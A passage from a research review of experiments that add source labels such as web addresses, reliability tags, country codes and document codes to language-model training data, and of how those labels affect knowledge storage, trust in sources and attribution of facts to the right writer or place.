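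Without solved examples in the prompt, the addresses raised the average by only 0.2 points. This fits an experiment with artificial grammars in which labels helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal the source. That is discouraging for cases like Bernklau's, where the prompt is very short, with just a name and a town.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's own recipe and found no gain. The average was 46.7, the same as for the standard model. They suggest that differences in the data, models or testing software may be responsible. Both groups found that addresses can help, but the benefit evidently depends on details that neither has identified.

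The two studies also appear to contradict each other on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Fan and colleagues found that perplexity fell faster with addresses than without, but Gao and colleagues found no improvement, with 13.3 for MeCo and 13.2 for the standard model.

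The two teams measured different things. Fan's team measured perplexity during training, when the address was in the model's input. Gao's team tested the finished model on new text, after the cooldown and presumably without addresses. Gao's team also used only domain names, while Fan's team used full addresses, which often contain the headline. Doe's article might be at "harbourgazette.example/2019/03/14/court-jails-dock-foreman-for-assault", and a model given this address can easily predict "dock foreman" in the first sentence.

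The follow-up study *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) confirmed this by splitting the address into parts. With only the part after the domain name, the training loss fell almost as fast as with the full address, but the benchmark average was 46.9, compared with 47.2 for the domain name alone and 47.7 for the full address. So the faster fall in perplexity mostly reflects copying from the address. A headline and date in the address still help with attribution, because they restore two of the lines that C4's punctuation rule deletes from Doe's page, but they don't restore the byline.

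### Which labels help, and where they must stand

The two groups also got different results with topic labels, which worked almost as well as addresses in Gao's experiment but had no effect in Fan's. *Beyond URLs* suggests the difference comes from how finely the labels divide the text. Gao's labels were short free-form phrases, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan's had only 576 possible combinations.

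Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested coarse and fine versions of each label, both before and after the text. The coarse quality score has three levels, and the fine score has two digits. They trained three models for every setting that beat the standard model's average of 46.7.

| Label | Average with label before text | Average with label after text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
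| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Only fine-grained labels helped when placed before the text. Combining two good labels gave no further gain. Of the labels placed after the text, the freely worded topics and the coarse quality score helped most, while the web address had almost no effect.

When the label comes at the end, the model has already read the document. In these runs its prediction of the label did count towards the loss, so it had to learn to work out the label from the text. With an address as the label, this gives the model practice in naming a text's source, a skill that MeCo does not train. The benchmark average barely changed, but the benchmarks contain no questions that test this skill.

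This practice can also have a drawback. The model trained to predict the fine quality score did so very accurately, but its internal representations contained less information about a document's topic than those of the model with the coarse score. The researchers suspect that it focused too much on the scores.

Another result weakens the link between the gain and provenance. The researchers put the same five new tokens before every document, so the tokens contained no information about any particular one. The average still rose by 0.4 points to 47.1, compared with a gain of 1.0 points with addresses. The model's use of these tokens varied with the quality of the text, as if they had become a rough quality label. Some of the benefit of a label may therefore come from giving the model a place to store what it infers from the text.

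### A test with thirteen *Guardian* writers

The same study contains the only experiment in this group that involves authors. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues ran 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers through their pretrained models. They trained a small classifier to identify the writer from a model's internal state after about the first 100 tokens. In a comparison using one of the models' middle layers, the classifier did best with models trained with web addresses or freely worded topics, and worst with the standard model.

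This is some evidence that source labels help a model distinguish writers. But the task was easy, and the classifier identified every writer correctly when it used later layers. It may also have relied partly on subject matter, because journalists often cover the same topics. Most importantly, it only had to sort articles by style into 13 known groups. A model can recognise that the same person wrote two court reports without representing that this person is called Jane Doe, or that Doe is not the defendant.

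### Naming a source in the prompt

The topic and format labels that failed to speed up training in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did turn out to be good for steering. Fan and colleagues had the model score each possible next token twice, once with the label and once without, and then exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ = 1 applies the label normally, and higher values strengthen its influence. With γ = 2 and the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

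Even a respectable source label can lead a model to a false attribution. When researchers steered a model with the address of the medical news site medicalxpress.com, it continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and the X-ray. The label had shifted the text towards medical topics, and the model credited Paris with discoveries made in Toronto (insulin) and Würzburg (X-rays). The model was small, and the researchers were deliberately exaggerating the label's influence.

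Li, Cai and Shen (2026) later found in *KoCo* that naming a reliable source can make answers more truthful. They replaced the address with three readable labels: the type of source, the type of content, and how long the information is likely to stay valid. A small language model assigned the labels from each page's address and text. They then trained Gao's finished MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens with these labels. On TruthfulQA, the resulting model scored 36.6 without a label in the prompt, 40.4 with labels for an official FAQ page, and 35.1 with labels for opinions on 4chan.

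These prompts changed all three labels at once, so the improvement may not come from the type of source. When Li, Cai and Shen left the source label out of training, the average score on their ten benchmarks hardly changed, from 53.48 to 53.43. As with the random strings, information about the source made almost no difference to the average score.

### Labels in a large model

The models described so far have at most 8 billion parameters. The Chinese company StepFun has used similar labels on a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters that uses about 11 billion of them for each token. StepFun trained it on more than 17 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as in Gao's main experiment. Each training text began with a readable label giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and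 the source. The report doesn't list the author among these fields.

For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model's predictions of the label counted towards the loss. After that, StepFun excluded them, as in MeCo, assuming the model had by then learned to use the labels. The early phase would not have taught the model to identify sources, because the label came first and the model had to predict it before seeing any of the text. It could learn little more than how common each label was.

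StepFun cites earlier research on metadata as its reason for adding the labels. Its controlled pretraining comparisons test other parts of the model's design, so they don't show what the labels contributed. But Step 3.5 Flash shows that a developer can label trillions of tokens and still produce a strong model. Adding an author field would be a small change wherever the crawler or extractor had saved the name.

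## Labels that teach a model which sources to trust

A source label might also affect how much a model believes the text that follows it, in the sense that it later answers questions as if the text were true. Most people trust a claim on 4chan less than the same claim in Wikipedia. Two experiments with artificial text, released in 2023 and 2024, suggested that a model can learn from labels alone which statements to rely on. MeCo later used real web pages to test a proposal from the 2024 experiment.

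### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, a pretrained language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised set of text. Here the text covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. For most of these people, the researchers replaced the name with a meaningless alias such as "xyz", so the model had to connect xyz to the right person before it could use what it had learned about them in pretraining.

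Many aliases had a definition, which was a line made up of a tag, the alias and a name. The tags were random six-character strings, such as "kvtmpa" and "rwqozl" (both invented for this report). Because the strings have no meaning, any difference in how the model treats them must come from the fine-tuning.

In stage one, the model trains on the line "kvtmpa xyz Cleopatra", which defines xyz as Cleopatra. It trains separately on five questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". The answers fit Cleopatra, so the model predicts them better if it connects them to the definition. Every definition labeled kvtmpa is true, meaning it matches the answers, and every definition labeled rwqozl is false. For example, one rwqozl line defines abc as Socrates, but the answers place abc in the United Kingdom.

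Stage two has definitions for new aliases and new people, but no questions. The alias xyz doesn't appear again, so only the tags connect the two stages.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kvtmpa (reliable) | xyz is Cleopatra | fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | rwqozl (unreliable) | abc is Socrates | do not fit Socrates |
| 2 | kvtmpa (reliable) | bgn is Darwin | none |
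| 2 | rwqozl (unreliable) | qwe is Curie | none |

The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. This time the correct answers matched the definitions under both tags, so a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on bgn and qwe. The fine-tuned model did better on aliases with the reliable tag. In the paper's illustration, it answers that qwe was a king, although the definition implies that qwe was a scientist.

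Nothing in stage two rewarded the model for this. Its training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to reproduce them about equally well, but it used them to different degrees. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it came from ordinary training rather than a special procedure.

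The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people. They present the results as curves and describe the differences as "small but significant". When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it gave fewer correct answers overall, but the gap between the tags was wider.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. One likely reason is that small models may not have learned the facts the experiment relies on, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2, in questions about films and books, and in a model that classifies images. In T5, which has a different design, the two-stage experiment produced the effect for the questions about people but not for those about films and books.

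### The unreliable tag did not cancel a false statement

Each false definition in stage one wrongly assigns two names to the same person. Copilot made a similar mistake when it treated Bernklau and the defendants in his reports as one man. If the model had learned to completely disregard definitions with the unreliable tag, the false definitions would have done no harm. But it scored slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on those with no definition.

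The model had therefore learned part of the false claim, even though five answers about each alias contradicted it and learning it could only make those answers harder to predict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is probably because the alias and the name appeared next to each other. When they asked for the name behind such an alias, the model never named the person the answers actually described. Labelling a website as unreliable would therefore probably weaken the effect of a false accusation published there, but not remove it.

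The researchers also varied how consistently each tag predicted the truth. When the tags predicted nothing, the model treated them alike, and the difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. At 95% consistency, the model absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag. A model could similarly absorb a newspaper's rare errors more readily because the newspaper is nearly always right.

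The oddest result came from a third tag, which first appeared in stage two. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the alias's definition had this new tag than if it had the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages. Every definition in the experiment had a tag, so a tag the model has never seen is the closest equivalent to text without a known source. If unlabelled web pages had the same effect, removing a label might make a model rely on a page more. The result is too unstable to support a firm prediction, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a model relies less on text from an unknown source.

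### How a tag could change what the model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two possible mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters. Let L(D) be the loss on a definition and L(Q) the loss on a question about the same alias. In the simplest form of training, a small step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

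change in L(Q) ≈ −η ∇L(D) · ∇L(Q)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. The dot product is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions, and training on the definition then also improves the answer to the question. Stage one may have made the gradients match well for the reliable tag and less well for the unreliable one.

The researchers measured this before the model had trained on any stage-two definition, and the gradients did match better for the reliable tag. They also expected the effect to weaken if the model processed more examples before each adjustment, and it did. But all the model's answers became worse too, so this test is inconclusive. Why the gradients match is also unknown.

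The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions differently depending on their tag, and learn in stage one to draw mainly on those with the reliable tag when it answers. To look for signs of this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state while it processed a question about an alias. The classifier couldn't tell which tag the alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition.

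The model therefore probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. A source can affect what a model learns from a statement without leaving a usable record of where the statement came from. Even if labels taught a model to prefer the *Harbour Gazette*, it might still be unable to identify which facts it learned from that newspaper. Document codes, which a later section covers, are an attempt to teach models to identify their sources.

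Word order made a large difference. The same classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag, as in "xyz kvtmpa Cleopatra". That order trains the model to predict the tag from the alias, and so to connect the alias to its source. The reverse order only trains it to predict the alias from the tag.

The person's name had to come last because of a related weakness called the reversal curse. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the name came before the alias, the model couldn't name the person behind the alias, and the gap between the tags disappeared on those questions. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a more natural example. A model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce Smith's name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". A byline above an article comes before the text, as the web addresses do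 in MeCo, so it might not teach a model to name the writer when given the article.

Models can also retain information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a smaller model on six sets of aliases, one after another. A simple classifier could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. In a version with two sets, further fine-tuning taught the model itself to report the correct set for about 80% of aliases. But when two training stages each included questions about every person, the classifier could identify which stage contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So the model had a fairly good record of when it was trained on a name but a poor one of when it was trained on a particular statement, and attribution requires the latter kind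 of record.

### Reliable means consistent with other text

In these experiments, a source counts as reliable if its statements help the model predict the rest of the training text. The model has no other way to tell what is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore warn that a website repeating a popular conspiracy theory would look reliable if enough other pages repeated it too.

Berglund and colleagues tested the same idea with readable labels in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning text also contained unsourced descriptions that agreed with one of the two news sources. The researchers then asked GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, about the remaining 20.

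The model gave the TechNews description 98% of the time when the unlabelled descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 100% of the time when 90% agreed, and 92% of the time when 75% agreed. When the sources were equally reliable, it gave the TechNews description 60% of the time, not far from an even split. At 75% agreement, the model followed the better source more often than that source had been right, as a good guesser should. However, these tests only required the model to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when it had to behave as the reliable source described.

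Without labels, a model has to rely on patterns in the statements themselves. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, it assigned 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the solutions. A false story repeated consistently across many pages may be similarly hard for a model to distinguish from the truth.

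More recent work shows that trained models distinguish between sources when a prompt names them, though imperfectly. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models consistently preferred more reputable sources, but repeating a claim from a weaker source could reverse the preference. The preferences they stated when asked also differed from how they behaved. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found models more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability. These results concern sources in the prompt, so they don't show whether labels in pretraining would help.

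### Seven-eighths junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested whether a label can help a model remember useful text. They generated biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. One reads in part, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

Allen-Zhu and Li generated every fact themselves, so they could measure in bits how much a model had stored. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They chose each person's university at random from 300, so that fact contains log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All the facts about one person, apart from the name, total 47.6 bits. A model stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training, and about 2 when each appeared 1,000 times.

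They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies, written in the same style but about people from a separate pool of 100 million. In their examples, each person in the pool appeared 0.2 times or less on average, so most never appeared and the model could learn almost nothing about the rest. They extended the training so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

The table converts their results into percentages of what a model stored after 100 encounters without junk.

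| Training text | Encounters with each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 100% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 5% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 33% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 67% |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Seven-eighths junk, special token on useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Seven-eighths junk, special token on useful text | 300 | 100% |

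At worst, junk in the training text cut the knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20. In a model with 100 million parameters, that would be a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography raised the amount tenfold, to about 50 million bits. When the model also saw each of those biographies 300 times, the loss disappeared.

The damage depended on the type of junk. When the junk seven-eighths of the text consisted of repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. The damage evidently came from a constant stream of new facts that never recurred. Storing them would not have helped the model, but each one still changed its parameters a little. The token may have worked because it let the model adjust to the two kinds of text separately.

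The model learned from training alone that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest adding the domain name to all pretraining text so that the model can learn by itself which sites are valuable. The model in this experiment learned which text was worth remembering. It did not learn to doubt the junk, which was no less accurate than the useful text.

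### Why one token may do less on real text

Real web pages differ from this artificial mixture in ways that could make a label less useful. The closest real equivalent of the special token is the coarse quality score that Fan and colleagues put before each document. It did not improve their benchmark average. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average fell from 46.7 to 45.8. But they used FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with a quality score of at least 3 out of 5. This had already removed most of the junk, so they did not test whether a label can protect a model from junk.

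In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with real web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. They attribute this to competition for limited storage. Unlike random junk, web text contains patterns that the model can use, so storing biographies leaves less room for those patterns.

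Suppose biographies make up a share r of the text and each fact accounts for a share p of the biographies. Let g be the improvement on web text from one more bit of storage. The model then gains from storing a biographical fact only if

r × p > (1 − r) × g

Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so g is smaller and rare facts become worth storing. A source label changes neither r nor p. If storage is the bottleneck, a label would probably help much less than it did against random junk.

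One of their remedies was to add short records, each giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation, to a set of Wikipedia biographies. When the records amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. Such a record for Jane Doe would include the fact that she is a journalist, whereas a label marking a text as reliable or worth remembering would not.

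### Believing a text and knowing who did what in it

The two original experiments could not have produced narrator–subject confusion, because their texts had no writer who could be confused with the subject. A definition links an alias to one person, and a biography describes one person. Doe's court report involves at least three people: the reporter, the defendant and the victim. The model has to identify which of them each statement is about before it matters whether the statement is true.

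Suppose a model misreads three out of ten reports in which Doe's name stands alone above a crime, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that it accepts whatever it takes a report to mean half the time. It then believes that Doe committed the crime in

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15,

or 15% of cases. Now a label teaches it that the *Harbour Gazette* is reliable, and it accepts what it takes the reports to mean 90% of the time. If it misreads as often as before, the false belief becomes more common:

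0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The label may be worth having, because it also makes the model more likely to accept the reports it reads correctly. But to protect Doe, the model has to misread fewer reports. If restoring "by" cuts the misreadings to one in a hundred, the false belief falls to 0.9%, even with the higher trust. These numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't carry out the two steps separately.

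Bernklau's articles appeared in newspapers that a good reliability label would have marked as trustworthy. That label would not have corrected the mistake, because the articles were presumably accurate and the false claim arose only when Copilot confused the reporter with the defendants. A label that identifies the newspaper could still help, as described earlier, by showing the model that the newspaper prints the reporter's name above a story.

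The two-stage design could test whether labels can teach a model to distinguish a text's writer from the person it describes. In stage one, one random tag would always precede the writer's name, and another would precede the subject's name. In stage two, accounts of crimes would appear under new names, each preceded by one of the tags, and the researchers would ask the model what each person had done. A model that had learned the roles would attribute the crimes only to people whose names followed the subject tag.

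## News models trained with and without the country of origin

Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on real news and counted how often the models answered a question about one country with a fact about another, an error that missing source information could plausibly cause. Their project, MAPLE, seems to be the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of removing that information. The experiments with web addresses scored models mainly on general knowledge, and the experiments with tags used invented text.

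A model asked when the school year starts will probably answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia or India. Mukherjee and colleagues think such a model has often learned the other answers too, but not which country each belongs to. News articles make this hard to learn because they seldom name the country when writing for local readers. Someone who can see the newspaper's name knows where "Schools reopen in January" applies, but a model trained on the sentence alone can't learn that from it.

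### The same news with and without labels

The articles come from News on the Web, a large collection of English-language online news that records each article's web address and country. Mukherjee and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of it, about a quarter of the amount in Gao's main experiment. One model in each pair was trained on labelled copies, with the web address, country and continent at the top, and the other on unlabelled copies of the same articles. The number of tokens, the architecture and the training settings were also the same for both.

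The main comparison uses one pair of 1-billion-parameter models and one pair of 3-billion-parameter models. Any difference within a pair should come from the labels or from chance. But the researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much models trained the same way would differ by chance.

### A question with two right answers

To count the errors, the researchers built LocalNewsQA, a benchmark of 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. All but 1,700 of the questions name the country, and each of those 1,700 has a different correct answer in a second country.

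One of them asks which pair of programme names the news coverage would use when a province is expanding full-day kindergarten for four- and five-year-olds. The answer is "JK-SK", for junior and senior kindergarten, in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The other options are "TK-K" and "Nursery-Reception".

The researchers put the question to a model twice, once with Canada in the prompt and once with the United States. They score each option by the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens, so that long options are not at a disadvantage. For each country, the margin between the two answers is

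m(country) = score("JK-SK") − score("Pre-K-K")

The model switches correctly if m(Canada) is above zero and m(United States) is below zero. A model that prefers "JK-SK" both times gets the Canadian version right but has not switched, so the researchers don't rely on accuracy alone. A pair also counts as a failure if the country moves the margin in the right direction but not below zero, for example from 0.4 for Canada to 0.1 for the United States.

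The kindergarten question is flawed because the word "province" suggests Canada. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the questions and then filtered out those whose wording revealed the country, but the filter missed this one. Three people checked a sample of 100 questions and accepted all 50 that named a country and 46 of the 50 that did not. One rejected question was about a prime minister but paired Jamaica with the United States, which doesn't have one. Faulty questions affect both models in a pair, so they probably add more noise than bias to the comparison.

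### Only one comparison isolates training

At each size, one model was pretrained with labels and one without, and each was tested with and without labels at inference time, giving four results. The table shows how often the models switched correctly.

| Model | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, trained without labels | 0% | 6.04% |
| 1 billion parameters, trained with labels | 0% | 7.78% |
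| 3 billion parameters, trained without labels | 0% | 21.36% |
| 3 billion parameters, trained with labels | 0% | 24.13% |

The zeros follow from the design because, when the prompt doesn't name a country, the two versions of a question are identical, so the model scores them the same and can't switch. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the two models when both have the country in the prompt. In that comparison, training with labels adds 1.74 percentage points at the smaller size and 2.77 at the larger, or about 30 and 47 of the 1,700 questions.

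Those differences are close to the smallest that a test of 1,700 questions can detect. If the two models' results were independent, each difference would be about twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably give a firmer result, but it wouldn't account for differences between training runs. The difference has the same sign at both sizes, which is somewhat reassuring.

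Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude that the benefit grows with model size, but this conclusion is less secure. The relative gain shrank, from 29% more switches to 13% more, and the smaller and larger models were given different prompts. For example, the prompt for the smaller models said that the question was about Sri Lanka, while the one for the larger models said "Answer for Sri Lanka, not a different country" and began with a special marker for the start of a text. Some of the rise from 6% to 21% may come from these differences.

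Even the best model switched correctly on only 24% of the questions. Some of those successes may be luck, since a model that reacted to country names at random would switch the wrong way as often as the right way. Counting the wrong-way switches would show how much of the 24% reflects knowledge.

### The larger gains have two causes

Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains from comparing a model that had labels both in training and in the prompt with a model that had them in neither. On the questions that don't name a country, the model with labels was more accurate by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and by 9.2 points at 3 billion. These gains combine what the model learned from labels with the advantage of being told which country the question is about.

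The switching rates show how much the second cause can matter. At the smaller size, the same mixed comparison would give

7.78 − 0 = 6.04 + 1.74

Naming the country in the prompt accounts for 6.04 points and training with labels for only 1.74, or 22% of the total. At the larger size, training accounts for 11%. If accuracy divided in the same proportions, training would explain about 1.5 of the 6.7 points at the smaller size and 1 of the 9.2 at the larger. This is a guess, because accuracy may not behave like switching.

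Mukherjee and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave the labelled prompts to other developers' models without further training. Qwen2.5-3B, a Chinese model trained on far more text than MAPLE, switched on 25.3% of the questions, compared with 25.1% for the labelled MAPLE model of similar size in the same analysis. A model can evidently acquire this ability without MAPLE's labels if it is trained on enough text and the prompt names the country. But results varied widely and did not always improve with size. Qwen3.5-2B switched on 22.4% of the questions and the larger Qwen3.5-4B on only 3.6%, so the test may partly measure how a model handles this prompt format.

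### A label that is missing when the model needs it

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested how well a model trained with labels performs without them. They trained another pair of 1-billion-parameter models, using a different architecture, and measured perplexity on 1,000 new articles, scoring only the article text and not the labels. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Article without labels | Article with labels |
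|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 9.97 | 9.85 |
| Trained with labels | 10.45 | 9.33 |

The model trained with country labels predicted articles better than the model trained without them when the labels were present, but worse when they were missing. Gao's MeCo recipe avoids a similar loss by ending training with unlabelled text.

Training with labels also mattered more here than it did for switching. Adding labels to the articles improved the perplexity of the model trained without them by only 0.12, while training with labels improved it by a further 0.52. The likely reason is that the questions in LocalNewsQA come with a sentence that names the country, which any model can read as ordinary English. A web address above an article is less useful to a model that hasn't learned what such addresses indicate.

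This limits how useful MAPLE can be to someone in Bernklau's position. A user who types a name and a town provides no source label, and the model trained with labels did worse when the label was missing. A search engine could attach the address of each page it finds, which would be closer to the condition where labels helped.

### The address told the models most

To find out which label mattered, the researchers trained five more 1-billion-parameter models, each with a different combination of the three labels. Of the single labels, the web address lowered perplexity most, and adding the country or continent to it lowered perplexity only slightly more. The test did not measure switching.

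In the 15.6 million training articles, 42.7% of web addresses already included a country code, usually as an ending such as ".lk" for Sri Lanka. Only 1.8% indicated the continent.

The models also seem to have learned the countries of many other sites. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the country from a model's internal state just after the labels and before the article. For a model trained on addresses, the classifier was right 89.5% of the time, about twice the share of addresses that contain a country code. For the unlabelled model, it used the headline instead and was right 52.0% of the time.

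The address taught these models where a publication is located. Gao showed with random strings that a label can raise benchmark scores without identifying a publisher, but a user couldn't type a random string to ask for the answer for Sri Lanka, because the model has to connect the label to something the user can name.

### What labels could not replace

Another set of models was each trained on news from three of the four continents. With or without labels, all of them were worse at predicting articles from the missing continent and articles from all four combined. Leaving out the Americas reduced performance the least, probably because much American news resembles news from other places in the collection.

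Labels can help a model sort its training text, but they can't make up for missing text. If the training text contains no articles by Jane Doe, labeling other articles with their authors won't teach the model that she is a reporter.

The researchers then tested the models on six benchmarks built by other groups, which cover everyday customs, social norms and survey opinions in different countries. On BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, scores rose by 9.4 points at the smaller model size and 13.5 at the larger. On GeoMLAMA the gains were 2.7 and 5.3 points, but the margins of error included zero. At each size, four of the six improvements were clearly above zero.

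All of these results again compare models given labels in both training and the prompt with models given labels in neither. They show that a MAPLE model trained with labels can use them on questions unlike those in LocalNewsQA, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

Another test has the same problem and a second one. The researchers asked the models to answer World Values Survey questions on behalf of particular countries, then placed the answers on a map of national values. The labelled models' answers were much closer to the requested country than the unlabelled models' answers. But the unlabelled models' answers fell outside the range of human countries, so moving towards the middle of the map would have brought them closer to almost every country. The requested country was among the three nearest in only 3 of 15 cases.

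### The wrong country and the wrong person

Of the three errors described at the start, MAPLE's is the closest to attributing a claim to the wrong source. A model that gives the American name for a Canadian kindergarten programme has repeated something true but applied it to the wrong place. Source information can prevent this, because where a newspaper is published often determines where its statements are true.

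Narrator–subject confusion is different because Doe and Roe appear in the same article, and a label on the whole article can't by itself show which of them wrote it. MAPLE also had no questions about who wrote a text.

A country label might still help a model interpret a lone name above a crime story, because the model could learn in which countries newspapers name the accused and in which, such as Germany, they often don't. MAPLE could not have shown this, since its text was in English and came from countries such as Nigeria, Ireland and the Philippines, but not Germany.

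The restriction to English may also make country labels look more useful than they would be in other languages. A question in English could concern any of the 17 countries, while one in Japanese almost certainly concerns Japan. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, presents a comparable test in 12 languages. Its 2,156 questions cover laws, dates, measurements and similar facts, and each answer depends on a place that the question does not name. Running this test on models trained with and without country labels would show whether the benefit extends beyond English.

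The paired measure could be adapted to authorship more directly. A researcher could take a court report with Doe's name above it and Roe's in the text, make a copy with the names swapped, and ask a model who struck the colleague in each version. A model that always chose the name at the top would be wrong both times, one that always chose Roe would be right once, and only one that distinguished the reporter from the person reported on would be right both times. The researcher could then use such pairs to compare how often models trained with and without bylines make the error that Copilot made.

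### Keeping a label and showing it

Mukherjee and colleagues advise developers to preserve provenance in training text, describing the benefit as modest but consistent. That description is fair, since the gain in switching is two or three points and the direction of the results is consistent, though only two pairs of models support the comparison that matters most here. The cost of labelling is hardly an objection, since StepFun labelled trillions of tokens for *Step 3.5 Flash*.

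Using labels at inference time can also cause problems. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave the model wrong labels for a growing share of questions, its accuracy fell. Even a correct label can affect answers where it isn't relevant. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) told five models which country a user was in and then made requests unrelated to geography. Qwen3-8B, asked for a metaphor about time, wrote "Time is a tide in Kiribati". Llama 3.1-8B brought the country into 31.7% of its answers when it was in both the system instructions and a user profile, compared with 0.04% when nothing mentioned a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16.0% of answers when the country was in the profile and 3.8% when it was in the system instructions.

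Replacing the country with the word "Unknown" did not fully solve the problem. Llama's rate was still as high as 2.86%, and some answers treated the word as a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". So many pages have lost their bylines that an author field would often be empty. These results suggest leaving the field out in such cases, since a model might treat the "Unknown" in "Author: Unknown" as a name.

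Developers can preserve a label without showing it to the model, which makes the advice easier to accept. If they store an article's address, country and author in separate fields, they can test later whether using them helps. Deleting them is hard to undo. The collection that MAPLE used lists each article's date, country, publication, address and title, but not its author, and its compilers clean the pages with jusText, whose rules tend to discard bylines. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment with authors' names would have to go back to the newspapers' own pages.

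## Teaching a model to name the document behind a fact

The web addresses and country labels described so far train a model to predict a text from its source. To tell a user where a fact comes from, the model has to do the reverse and predict the source from the text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train this ability directly, using a method they call source-aware training. They gave every document a code, trained a model on the coded documents, and then taught it to follow each answer with the code of the supporting document.

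### A hundred thousand documents about invented people

The researchers built BioCite, a collection of 100,000 short documents, from the biographies of invented people. The documents average about four sentences, and each mixes facts about two to four people. One document includes the facts that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and that Isaiah Brown studied graphic design, along with facts about two other people. That document's code is "bro-goo-aus-joh", which combines the first three letters of the four surnames in random order. Every fact appears in only one document, so every question has only one correct code.

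Khalifa and colleagues continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on BioCite. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. For example, when asked where Lora Johnston works, the model had to answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the document's code. They tested it on questions about the other half. The model had trained on those documents and their codes but had not been fine-tuned to cite them, so it could cite them correctly only if pretraining had linked the facts to the codes.

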